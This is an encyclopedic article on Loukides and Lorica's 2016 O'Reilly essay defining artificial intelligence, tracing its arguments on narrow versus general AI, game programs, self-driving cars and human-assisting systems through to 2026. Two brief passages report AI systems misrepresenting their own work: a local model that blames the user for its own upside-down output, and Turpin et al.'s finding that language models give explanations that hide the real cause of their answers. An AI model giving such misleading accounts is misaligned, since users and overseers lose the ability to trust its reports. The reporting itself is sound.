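# "What Is Artificial Intelligence?", the 2016 O'Reilly essay by Mike Loukides and Ben Lorica

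## The essay, its authors and its definition of artificial intelligence

*What is Artificial Intelligence?* is an essay by Mike Loukides and Ben Lorica, who both worked for the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. It appeared on 29 June 2016 on O'Reilly Radar, the company's online publication, and explained the state of artificial intelligence (AI) to people who build software. Loukides and Lorica held that the successful systems of the day were narrow, each able to do one kind of task but unable to transfer its skill to another. They thought general intelligence, the ability to solve many different kinds of problems, was more than ten years away. They expected much of AI's value to come from helping people make decisions, and they thought most fears of superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) were really fears of human nature. These views all depend on what "artificial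 intelligence" means, but Loukides and Lorica began the essay by refusing to define the term.

### Authors, readers and publication

Loukides edited technical books. O'Reilly Media's biography of him lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in English literature, and an undated profile from Arizent, a business-information company, gives his title as vice president of content strategy. Lorica was the data specialist. A copy of O'Reilly's data page archived a week after the essay came out lists the essay first and gives Lorica's title as director of content strategy for data. According to O'Reilly Media's conference biography, he had applied machine learning in direct marketing, market research and finance, and by 2018 he was the company's chief data scientist.

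O'Reilly Media's *Program Presents Leaders in Applied AI* (2016), a press release of 7 July, announced the company's first AI conference, to be held in New York that September with Lorica as one of two program chairs. The company offered developers and business people practical sessions that it said academic conferences did not provide. The essay suits the same readers. Loukides and Lorica told them that nobody needs to know how to implement a complex algorithm any more, because it is enough to install a library and tag some training data.

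The essay appeared in several forms. O'Reilly issued it as a free report, Lorica and Loukides (2016), *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, in the same month as the Radar article. Lorica posted the same text on his own site, Gradient Flow, with his name first, and the website Living Library reposted the opening. In April 2018 O'Reilly published a seven-page booklet, Loukides and Lorica (2018), *What Is AI?*, which a library catalogue lists as an excerpt from the report. According to the publisher's summary, the authors "offer a definition of AI" in the booklet, although they call such a definition impossible in the essay.

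### Earlier pieces on Radar

Lorica and a colleague, Roger Magoulas, had started a Radar series on AI in May 2014. In *Welcome to Intelligence Matters*, they asked for a good current definition of AI and asked how AI related to the machine learning that companies were already using. Machine learning programs derive their behaviour from data, so nobody has to write every rule by hand. Their lead correspondent for the series was Beau Cronin, a computational neuroscientist who had co-founded two startups. A month later, in *AI's dueling definitions*, Cronin (2014) replied that people who argue about AI have different ideas of what it is. He described four of these ideas, and Loukides and Lorica later drew on his list.

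Loukides came to the subject separately. In November 2014, O'Reilly Media published his "Artificial intelligence: summoning the demon", a reply to a warning by Elon Musk. In it, he was suspicious of the habit of redefining human intelligence each time a computer wins another game, but he also asked who would want to define it by chess in the first place.

His next piece, *Artificial intelligence?* (June 2015), already makes the point that opens the 2016 essay. Loukides wrote that computers that win at chess or the television quiz *Jeopardy!* help show what intelligence isn't, but leave open what it is. He compared the problem with synthetic life. He thought an engineer could probably build a system that has boundaries, uses energy, grows, reproduces and responds to its surroundings, but he bet that people still would not call it alive. He also borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese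 Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese carries out a translation program by hand. Loukides thought that a computer, like that person, translates without understanding.

These pieces give some clues about who wrote what. The 2016 essay has two authors but uses "I" four times without indicating which of them is speaking. Several passages can be traced to Loukides: the opening paradox, the remark that a machine in Turing's test has to be evasive, the comparison of search engines to the *Star Trek* computer, and an argument about thorium reactors. Either man could have written the rest. Twelve days after the essay, in *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, Loukides (2016) quoted a sentence by Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and added "I only partially agree." The essay quotes the same sentence without that reservation. Perhaps Lorica wrote that passage, or perhaps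 Loukides saved his doubts for his own article.

### Five axes in place of a definition

The essay begins, "Defining artificial intelligence isn't just difficult; it's impossible." Its main reason is that nobody really understands human intelligence. This reason is weaker than it looks, because people can define an ability by what it achieves without knowing how humans come by it. Cronin had quoted such a definition: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Loukides and Lorica themselves cite the Wright brothers, who succeeded at flight once they stopped imitating birds. Later in the essay they fall back on a more modest claim, that no single definition serves every purpose, which is much easier to defend and is the one they go on to use.

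In place of a definition they offer five axes along which to describe a system:

- Strength: how intelligent the system is
- Breadth: whether it handles a single kind of task or many
- Training: the way it learns
- Capabilities: the sorts of work people give it
- Autonomy: whether it helps a person or acts alone

Each axis is a spectrum, and a system is a point in the space the axes define. This description is only approximate, because the kinds of work people give a system are more like a list than a scale. Still, the scheme separates qualities that the word "intelligent" combines. For example, a chess program can be very strong but have almost no breadth.

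Supervised learning trains a system on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Loukides and Lorica describe the standard procedure for photographs, in which developers give the system millions of correctly tagged pictures, then test it on others whose tags they already know. The weakness is overfitting, where the system learns the peculiarities of the examples and then does badly on new ones. In unsupervised learning, the system finds groups and structure in unlabelled data. Semi-supervised learning uses a few labels along with much unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and receives rewards, as when a robot scores for crossing a field without falling over. Loukides and Lorica place semi-supervised and reinforcement learning between supervised and unsupervised learning. This is doubtful for reinforcement learning, because a reward is a different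 kind of feedback from a label, not simply less of it.

Loukides and Lorica expected the next big advance to come from unsupervised learning, and they cited LeCun's statement that "true AI" requires it. In an article of his own, Loukides objected that children do far less unsupervised learning than people suppose, since parents praise new words, play peekaboo, and name the car and the house while pointing at a picture book. He thought the larger task was transferring ideas from one field to another.

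Neither text names self-supervised learning, the method behind today's chatbots, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of its data. The essay comes close when it mentions researchers who were trying to predict the next frames of a video, and says that success would require a system to build up an understanding of how the world works. A language model is a neural network that learns from the same kind of prediction, using text instead of video.

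Amazon's recommendation engine and Anthropic's chatbot Claude show how the axes work in practice. Loukides and Lorica call the recommendation engine "certainly AI". O'Reilly Media lists Claude as Loukides's co-author on two Radar articles from May 2026.

| Axis | Amazon's recommendation engine | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Sorts through more products and purchases than any shop assistant could | Expert level in much of programming and mathematics, less even elsewhere |
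| Breadth | Narrow: it suggests things to buy | Wide: the same model writes, translates, programs and answers questions |
| Training | Learns from records of what shoppers looked at and bought | Self-supervised learning on text, then supervised and reinforcement learning |
| Capabilities | Predicting what a customer may want | Conversation, writing, analysis, programming, operating other software |
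| Autonomy | Picks its suggestions unsupervised, while the shopper decides whether to buy | Ranges from answering one question to carrying out a long task alone |

Breadth separates the two most clearly, and the essay's case about general intelligence rests entirely on it. The training row is harder to fill in than Loukides and Lorica's spectrum suggests. A program that predicts the next purchase is doing supervised learning, because past purchases serve as labels even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. A program that uses the same records to group products that sell together is doing unsupervised learning. Claude's training combines several methods, so it has no single place on the spectrum. Its autonomy also varies, depending on how much the user delegates to it.

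### Three notions of intelligence

Loukides and Lorica next compare three things people may want from an intelligent machine. The comparison follows Cronin's four pictures of AI: a partner in conversation, an android, a reasoner and problem-solver, and a learner from big data.

Conversation comes first because of Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it take it for a human. The test doesn't cover skills such as driving a car or assembling a circuit. It also rewards dodging questions and making mistakes, as people do, since a machine that was never wrong would be recognizable as a machine.

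A machine that moves about in the world has to meet different standards. Driving to the store is a poorly defined task that the car must carry out under its own control. Evasive or mistaken answers help a machine count as intelligent in a chat, but they disqualify it on a highway, where they may kill someone. This difference is the essay's best evidence that the meaning of "intelligence" depends on the job.

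Under the remaining definition, AI is the building of systems that answer questions and solve problems, with no need for conversation or a body. Loukides and Lorica call this the simpler definition, and the publisher's summary of the 2018 booklet adopts it outright. Drawing on Cronin, they describe a difficulty with it. Early researchers assumed that problems clever adults find hard would also be hard for machines, but the reverse turned out to be closer to the truth. Loukides and Lorica note that few three-year-olds can play Go, but all of them recognise their parents without needing a large set of tagged images. A list of solved problems can therefore mislead anyone who ranks them by how hard they are for people.

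Loukides and Lorica conclude that what we mean by intelligence depends on what we want it to do. They warn that the move from narrow to general AI will not be easy without well-defined goals and a way to measure whether a system has reached them.

### Machine learning as AI, and Huggins's remark

The comparison omits Cronin's fourth picture, the learner from big data, but Loukides and Lorica later use it to decide what counts as AI. They say that almost all machine learning does, even decision trees and programs that sort data into clusters. Their reason is that the more successful parts of AI took the name "machine learning" when AI fell into disrepute, and they see no need to keep a distinction that began as a way to avoid embarrassment. This answers the question Lorica and Magoulas had asked in 2014. The broad definition also suited O'Reilly, which had an AI conference to fill, because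 it meant that many readers were already working on AI.

Cronin had thought the usual machine-learning methods too limited to express the problems a sophisticated intelligence must solve, and had complained that "AI" had become a marketing label. Loukides and Lorica can include what he would leave out because they separate whether a system is AI from how much it can do. A spam filter is AI because it learns from data, though it is narrow, since it learns only to filter spam. They apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo, the game-playing programs that had beaten human champions.

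In ordinary speech, people use the term "artificial intelligence" more narrowly than this. Near the end of the essay, Loukides and Lorica recall a remark by Jason Huggins, who describes himself in *Robots or Humans* (2014) as the creator of the web-testing tool Selenium and of Tapster, a robot that tests mobile devices. Huggins said that robots are always in the future. Occasionally a piece of robotics becomes part of the present, and people stop calling it robotics. To someone in the 1920s, a modern dishwasher would have been a super-intelligent robot. Loukides and Lorica think the same is happening to AI, and they point to Amazon's recommendations, GPS navigation, automatic photo tagging and the chess programs that serious players practise against.

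That raises a problem for their claim that nobody had yet built a general intelligence. If the meaning of "intelligence" shifts with the goal, and people stop calling a thing AI once it works, the claim might be impossible to disprove, whatever anyone builds. Cronin had warned that even well-informed people switch between meanings mid-conversation and end up talking nonsense.

Despite this, the claim holds for 2016. Some of the criteria Loukides and Lorica give for general intelligence can be tested, such as solving different kinds of problems without domain-specific programming, adapting to unexpected situations, and learning to speak from a year or two of recordings. No system of the time came close to meeting any of these, so the claim held whichever one a reader cared about most. But Loukides and Lorica also say a general intelligence should make human judgments, learn without supervision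 and choose for itself what it wants to learn, and they never say which requirements are essential or how many would be enough. Their claim therefore has no clear answer for a system that meets only some of them, such as Claude, which handles many kinds of problems without being programmed for each one but still learns what the people who train it choose.

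## Game-playing programs and the gap between narrow and general intelligence

Loukides and Lorica used three programs that had beaten human champions to show that AI was still narrow. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before the essay came out. None could play either of the other two games.

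### How the programs worked

Deep Blue relied on search. From the current position, it examined possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, at up to 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed for chess. A formula scored the positions it reached, and the program chose the move leading to the best score it could force. Engineers and grandmasters had picked the thousands of features in that formula, such as king safety, and had given the program a library of openings. Almost all its knowledge of chess came from people, and none of it was useful outside chess.

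Watson had to answer clues written in ordinary English, often with puns. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, gathered evidence for each one, scored the evidence with more than a hundred techniques and combined the scores into a confidence level. It buzzed only when that level was high enough. Loukides and Lorica call Watson a rule-based system with other algorithms added. That understates the role of statistics, because Watson learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions how much weight to give each score. But their main point still holds. Watson only answered questions, and specialists had to retune it for each new field, such as medical diagnosis.

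Go offers far more moves per turn than chess, and nobody knew how to write a good scoring formula for it. DeepMind therefore trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, both networks guided the search towards promising moves. Loukides and Lorica accepted that this design was more general than Deep Blue's, but noted that the code still relied on a lot of hand-crafted knowledge. They said the same software could not master chess, but the same general approach "probably" could.

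### What a general intelligence would have to do

In the essay, Loukides and Lorica wrote that a general system should solve varied problems without domain-specific programming, adapt to the unexpected, learn without supervision, choose what to learn and follow several pursuits. They did not think that progress in machine learning was bringing such a system much closer. They based this view on how existing systems learned, the expert tuning those systems needed and the limits of faster hardware.

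### Learning from labels

Loukides and Lorica think supervised learning amounts to pattern recognition, which is why they took up LeCun's call for unsupervised learning. AlphaGo's training was partly supervised, since it began by imitating human moves, which served as labels.

DeepMind soon stopped training on human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver et al., 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of a game and random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It also won 90 games out of 100 against the shogi program Elmo, and 60 out of 100 against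 an earlier DeepMind program at Go. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and an artificial time limit. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under better conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

The essay's "Probably" came true in less than eighteen months. But AlphaZero needed exact rules and a definite result to learn from, and the researchers trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go.

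Language models weakened the argument more. Their self-supervised training needs no tagged data. This largely meets LeCun's condition, although developers then train chatbots further with human examples and rewards. It doesn't fulfill another hope in the essay, that a machine might discover structure from "much less data", as people and animals do. A child hears a few million words a year, while OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

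### Tuning by experts

Loukides and Lorica also noted that these successes depended on tuning by hand. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, had called tuning "almost like an art form" and thought that only a few hundred people could do it. Loukides and Lorica asked whether a system that needs years of such work is really artificial intelligence. They went further and concluded that tuning makes a system narrow, because "you're almost certainly optimizing for something, for some specific application."

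That conclusion turned out to be wrong. AlphaZero had already weakened it, since Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves. The mistake became clear with language models, which show that a narrow objective can require broad ability. Their developers optimise for something specific, the prediction of text, but the text includes chess commentary, court judgments, computer code and proofs, and a model cannot predict all of it well without learning a good deal about each subject. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), draws the same contrast between language models and AlphaGo. Sloan says that people trained both for a purpose, but that the mechanism and scale of language-model training did something new.

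The argument still holds in a weaker form. Tuning no longer confines a system to one application, but it strongly influences which tasks the system does well. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and its gains have come in programming and mathematics. The method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

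### More hardware

Loukides and Lorica were more cautious about hardware. They expected more and faster machines to produce better Go and chess programs, but saw this as progress on problems that AI could already solve. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether computing power would also lead from narrow to general intelligence.

Their doubt was partly technical, because the steps a program must run in sequence limit how much it gains from more processors. If those steps are a tenth of the work, no number of processors can make the program more than ten times faster. AlphaGo could examine thousands of alternatives at once, but then had to compare them and choose one move. It reportedly ran on 280 graphics processors (GPUs), and Loukides and Lorica asked what would happen with 280,000. Neural network training turned out to divide well among processors, and by 2025 Elon Musk's company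 xAI was training models on about 200,000 GPUs.

In *Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern calls the opposing view a radical theory. It holds that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. On this account, small networks learn superficial patterns or memorise their data, but larger ones can be forced into real learning if the problems are hard and varied enough. GPT-3 was early evidence for this view. Given a few examples in its instructions, it could translate or do simple arithmetic without retraining, while smaller versions mostly failed.

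Scale therefore did help produce generality, but only when combined with broad data. More processors would just have made AlphaGo better at Go, so Loukides and Lorica were right about the programs they discussed.

### Gato and Loukides's later articles

In May 2022 DeepMind broke the pattern of one program for each task with Gato, a single neural network that Scott Reed and colleagues (2022) trained on 604 tasks and described in *A Generalist Agent*. It played Atari video games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato converts words, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model does. It has about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. On more than 450 of the tasks it scored over half as well as an expert, usually a specialised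 program whose recorded play Gato had learned to copy.

O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* identifies Gato's achievement as learning Space Invaders without losing the ability to chat. This is a weaker result than transfer, in which learning one skill helps with another. Reed and colleagues tested transfer on tasks they had held out of training, and found that the earlier training helped with some tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, was more confident. In a post reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, he wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

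Loukides disagreed in *Closer to AGI?*, which O'Reilly published on 7 June 2022. He conceded that Deep Blue had been easy to dismiss because it could only play chess, whereas models could now do many different things. But Gato had no wish to do any of them, he argued, and could not say that it would rather play chess than Go. Loukides thought that the ability to refuse was as important to intelligence as the ability to solve equations, and gave the examples of a child who won't do homework and a dog that won't sit. He and Lorica had made a similar demand in their 2016 essay, before Gato existed, when they asked for a system that chooses what to learn.

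Loukides also doubted that making models larger would eliminate their mistakes. GPT-3 had got basic facts wrong in an article about the United Methodist Church, although its training data probably included most of the press coverage of the church. Training it on a few gigabytes of church documents might fix that, but Loukides asked how many such datasets a system would need to be accurate on every topic. He preferred to take a large general model and train it further for each job, as GitHub had done with its programming assistant Copilot and O'Reilly with O'Reilly Answers. He was about half right. Further training for particular skills became very important, but the leading developers put those skills into one general model and did not need a separate dataset for every subject.

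Three months later, in *The Problem with Intelligence*, Loukides (2022) rejected the question altogether, arguing that intelligence is always specific to the application. An Amazon recommender succeeds if the customer likes one suggestion in ten, while a self-driving car must meet a far higher standard, and neither standard has anything to do with an eagle's understanding of flight. He wrote that general intelligence assumes a single definition, so whether Gato had it was "a side show we don't need." This conclusion goes too far, because a system can be general by meeting many different standards, each suited to its own task, without a single definition. The 2016 essay's own test, solving different kinds of problems without domain-specific programming, works this way.

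By July 2025, in O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down*, Loukides was judging systems by their results. Qwen3-30B, a language model running on his laptop, wrote a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The program's animation showed the towers upside down, and when he asked for a correction, the model replied that he must be looking at it the wrong way. He did not care whether the model had found the solution in its training data or elsewhere. With 15 disks the puzzle takes 32,767 moves, and he argued that a sensible person would also look up a method or write a program. He counted doing so as reasoning. He still called himself a "nonbeliever" in AGI, rather than a skeptic, because nobody could say what intelligence was.

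### The criteria in 2026

General models now meet the requirement that a system solve different kinds of problems without domain-specific programming. They write, translate and program, and AI has also solved problems that defeated specialists for decades. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", or give infinite values. The result has caused some controversy, and mathematicians have had trouble learning from the 166-page proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford describes how hard it is to extract any human understanding from it.

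Whether systems can follow several pursuits depends on what counts as a pursuit. A chatbot can switch between unrelated jobs within a conversation, which meets a loose definition. For longer projects, the best measurements come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed that the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months.

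The measurements are rough and mostly concern software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. It also reports that the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks, and it puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, not four. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so this criterion is only partly met.

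Models also partly meet the requirement of adapting to the unexpected. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, with an added, irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations. Those models were older, but METR's recent tests still found weakness on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

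AI systems have only partly met the essay's requirement for unsupervised learning. They can now learn without labels, but nobody has shown one that learns to speak from a year or two of recordings, the example given in the essay.

People still choose what AI systems learn by picking the data and the goals, and people set the Navier–Stokes problem. Commentators disagree about whether this matters. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an argument that a system can be intelligent without starting anything itself, like an oracle that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. A critic there replies that the argument never really addresses whether general intelligence requires agency. Loukides's test of disobedience does not settle the question either, since when chatbots refuse requests, it is often because their developers trained them to.

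### The forecasts

In his 2014 O'Reilly reply to Musk, Loukides guessed that anything better than "a crude approximation to human intelligence" was 20 to 50 years away. Two years later, Loukides and Lorica reported estimates of 10 to 50 years for general intelligence; their own answer was "more than 10 years," possibly much more. They also cited a survey in which experts gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. The figures match those from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

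The forecast's ten years ended in June 2026. The forecast was too slow if the test is breadth, and Sloan wrote in January that generality had been achieved, but it arguably still holds if a system must choose what it learns. The 2014 guess has held up less well, because a system that solves a Millennium Prize problem arrived within twelve years, and it is more than a crude approximation to human intelligence, at least in mathematics.

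The survey's predicted dates are still far off, but they now look too late. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold in another year. That growth would apply to tasks with checkable answers, and most jobs also include work that is much harder to score.

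## Self-driving cars, GPS navigation and who makes the decisions

A self-driving car looks much less narrow than a game-playing program, so it is a harder case for the essay. Loukides and Lorica point out that it must recognise street signs and obstacles, reason about traffic rules, plan a route, and keep revising all of this as conditions change. They write that it "incorporates just about all of AI", but nobody would expect it to hold a conversation or lay out a garden.

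### Adding up narrow abilities

Loukides and Lorica imagined adding abilities to a car one program at a time, with one bot that talks about where to go, another that recommends restaurants, and another that plays chess with a bored passenger. They concluded that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence", because generality depends on how well abilities work together, not on how many there are.

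Loukides and Lorica were right that a car would use separate programs to talk and to drive. Tesla put the chatbot Grok into its cars in July 2025, but at launch Grok could not give the car any commands.

The argument is partly true by definition, though, because a collection of unconnected programs can't be general if generality means integration. It doesn't establish where integration comes from. Loukides and Lorica expected a general system to combine many techniques, such as AlphaGo's pattern matching, Watson's rules and Deep Blue's search. It worked better to train one network on many kinds of data, so that different tasks could draw on the same learning. DeepMind's Gato gave mixed evidence that this helps with new tasks.

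In October 2024 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and outputs text, including the coordinates of the path the car should follow. Waymo's researchers trained it to plan a path, detect objects and map the road all at once, and its results improved on all three. It was not ready for use on the road because it could handle only a few video frames, could not use laser sensors and needed a lot of computing power.

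By December 2025, Waymo was describing a driving system with a component trained using Gemini. This component interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle, while a faster one combines data from the car's sensors. General-purpose models are therefore used in driving, but only as part of a larger system. The car still can't lay out a garden, although Gemini can help someone plan one. Waymo started with a general model and specialized it for driving, whereas Loukides and Lorica had considered moving from specialized systems to general ones.

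AI agents also weaken the claim that narrow programs can never add up to something general. In an agent, a language model can choose among tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a chess program, and combine their results. It seems that a collection of mostly narrow programs can add up to something general, as long as one of them is already fairly general.

### The 2016 bus collision

Loukides and Lorica say that only one accident had been the fault of a Google car, and that it happened because Google had modified the algorithms to make the cars drive more like humans and take more risks. Google's report on the collision, in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016, supports part of this. Engineers had recently taught the cars to keep to the right of a wide lane before a right turn, as human drivers do. The car was doing this when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way.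 It stopped, edged back towards the middle of the lane at about two miles an hour, and hit the side of a passing bus.

The human-like habit put the car behind the sandbags, but the collision happened because the software misjudged a risk, not because it accepted more risk. The software had predicted that the bus would give way, and the test driver had expected the same. Google accepted "some responsibility" and changed the software to predict that buses will yield less often.

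The accident also shows that people decide how a driverless car behaves. Engineers had chosen the car's position in the lane well before it reached the sandbags. Loukides and Lorica expected people to make harder choices in advance too, such as whether a car should drive into a crowd to save its passenger. They doubted that anyone would ask the robots, and thought carmakers would discuss the matter in their boardrooms.

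### Easy and difficult driving

Loukides and Lorica claimed that driving in safe, comfortable conditions would be easy for robots, and that driving in dangerous ones, such as on a mountain road in a blizzard, would be much harder. They also thought that AI systems could already drive better than most people. That was premature in 2016, when Google's cars normally carried test drivers. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020.

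The evidence is much better now. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. These are Waymo's own calculations, but they use crash reports that federal regulators require, and outsiders can check them. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury-causing crashes would still be about three quarters.

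Waymo's empty miles also weaken the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from California's regulator to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, and found that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles. This makes Waymo's injury figures look better, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. The empty miles matter much less for injuries to people outside the car. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93.

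Waymo has a good record on city streets, where pedestrians make driving harder. Its recent trouble came on freeways, which have no crossings or traffic lights. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department as citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones."

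Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It has paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but, according to Sataua, still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Its crash statistics can't resolve the dispute because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

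The cars seem to struggle more with unusual situations than with dangerous ones. Loukides described this better in his 2014 reply to Musk, published by O'Reilly Media, than he and Lorica did two years later. He noted that Google's cars relied on very detailed maps. Reading the colour of a traffic light is easy if you already know where it is, but finding the light in a scene is hard. People also know what traffic cones mean, and they cope surprisingly well with the unexpected. When construction closes a road, the map no longer matches it. Driving in a blizzard remains largely untested in Waymo's figures, which come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

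Even these cars do not make every decision alone, since remote staff can help when one has trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" and that calling it autonomous is wrong.

### GPS as a model of assistance

GPS navigation is the essay's main example of a system that leaves decisions to people. Finding the best route through traffic is difficult, and a computer does it better than most drivers, but the driver can ignore its advice. Loukides and Lorica note that when the device announces it is "recalculating route", a person has made a decision or a mistake, and the system is adapting to it.

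They call this intelligence augmentation, or IA, and ask whether it or AI is more valuable. They cite *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), by the technology reporter John Markoff, for the history of the question. Markoff traced it to two laboratories near Stanford University in the 1960s. John McCarthy wanted to build machines that reproduced human abilities, while Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted machines to extend them at the other laboratory. The same technology can often serve either purpose, so Markoff put much of the responsibility on its designers.

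Loukides and Lorica sided with Engelbart. They thought AI should supply information, predict consequences and make recommendations, and they considered a future in which it serves us "much more likely" than one in which we serve it. They also believed that AI tends to become intelligence augmentation (IA), as when chess programs that had beaten the champions became practice partners. But some navigation software has since gone from advising drivers to replacing them. In a robotaxi, software plans the route and drives the car, and the passenger chooses only the destination.

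Their prediction also leaves out a third possibility, in which people keep the right to decide but stop using it, as when a driver follows GPS advice without looking at the road. Loukides was aware of this problem in 2014, when he passed on a suggestion from the data scientists DJ Patil and Hilary Mason to search Google for "GPS" and "cliff". The search turns up stories of drivers who went off cliffs because they followed GPS directions. A friend who made propellers had told him similar stories about boats and islands. Loukides wrote in O'Reilly Media's article that the danger lies in "forgetting that an assistive technology is assistive".

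This undermines his point in the same article that computers make good assistants because an assistant doesn't have to be 100% accurate. That is true only while someone is catching the errors. Users who stay alert with a device that is wrong every day may stop checking one that is wrong once a year.

### From advice to collaboration

Loukides (2018), in *The working relationship between AIs and humans isn't master/slave*, discussed the opposite failure, distrust of the machine. He had read that cancer doctors did not trust IBM's Watson. They learned nothing new when it agreed with their treatment plan, and concluded that it was incompetent when it disagreed. Loukides thought they were reacting as anyone would to a consultant who refused to give reasons. At an IBM demonstration years earlier, he had been impressed that Watson could show the evidence for each possible answer. He wanted doctors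 to argue with the machine as they would with a colleague, and to treat its answer as one more opinion.

The proposal addresses blind trust as well as blind distrust, because a driver who knows why the GPS chose a road can notice when the reason is bad. Chatbots now make such conversations easy, but their explanations can mislead. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always "A". The language models they tested then chose "A" more often and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. A doctor who argued with such a system might therefore never learn the real reason for its answer.

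By June 2025 Loukides was more worried about institutions. In *Normal Technology at Scale*, published by O'Reilly, he largely agreed with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who hold that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies. He repeated his objection to Gato, that AI cannot want anything, but he stressed the risk of scale. Employers used to reject qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, with a person making each decision. Now a company can reject them en masse and blame the AI. Unlike a driver who follows GPS directions over a cliff, a company that relies on such a system harms other people. Loukides held that a human is always responsible.

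He returned to oversight that December in O'Reilly's *What If?*, written with Tim O'Reilly, the company's founder. *What If?* compares a future in which AI transforms the economy within the decade with one in which AI spreads as a normal technology. One sign of the slower future would be useful systems whose unreliability forces people to keep checking them, limiting the gain in productivity. They thought the most likely outcome was in between, with something like general intelligence for coding, text and video, and slower progress in physical tasks and complex reasoning. The freeway ban fits their view of physical tasks, but the year's results in mathematics make their caution about reasoning look misplaced.

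### Agents that work alone

Software agents now carry out long programming jobs with little supervision, and they fit the GPS model poorly. A GPS gives advice before each turn, while the driver can see the road, but an agent makes hundreds of small choices and then presents the finished work. The developer still sets the goal and can reject the result, so an agent is more like a taxi, whose passenger names the destination and leaves the driving to someone else. However, judging whether a program that passes its tests is well built is much harder than seeing whether a taxi has reached the right address.

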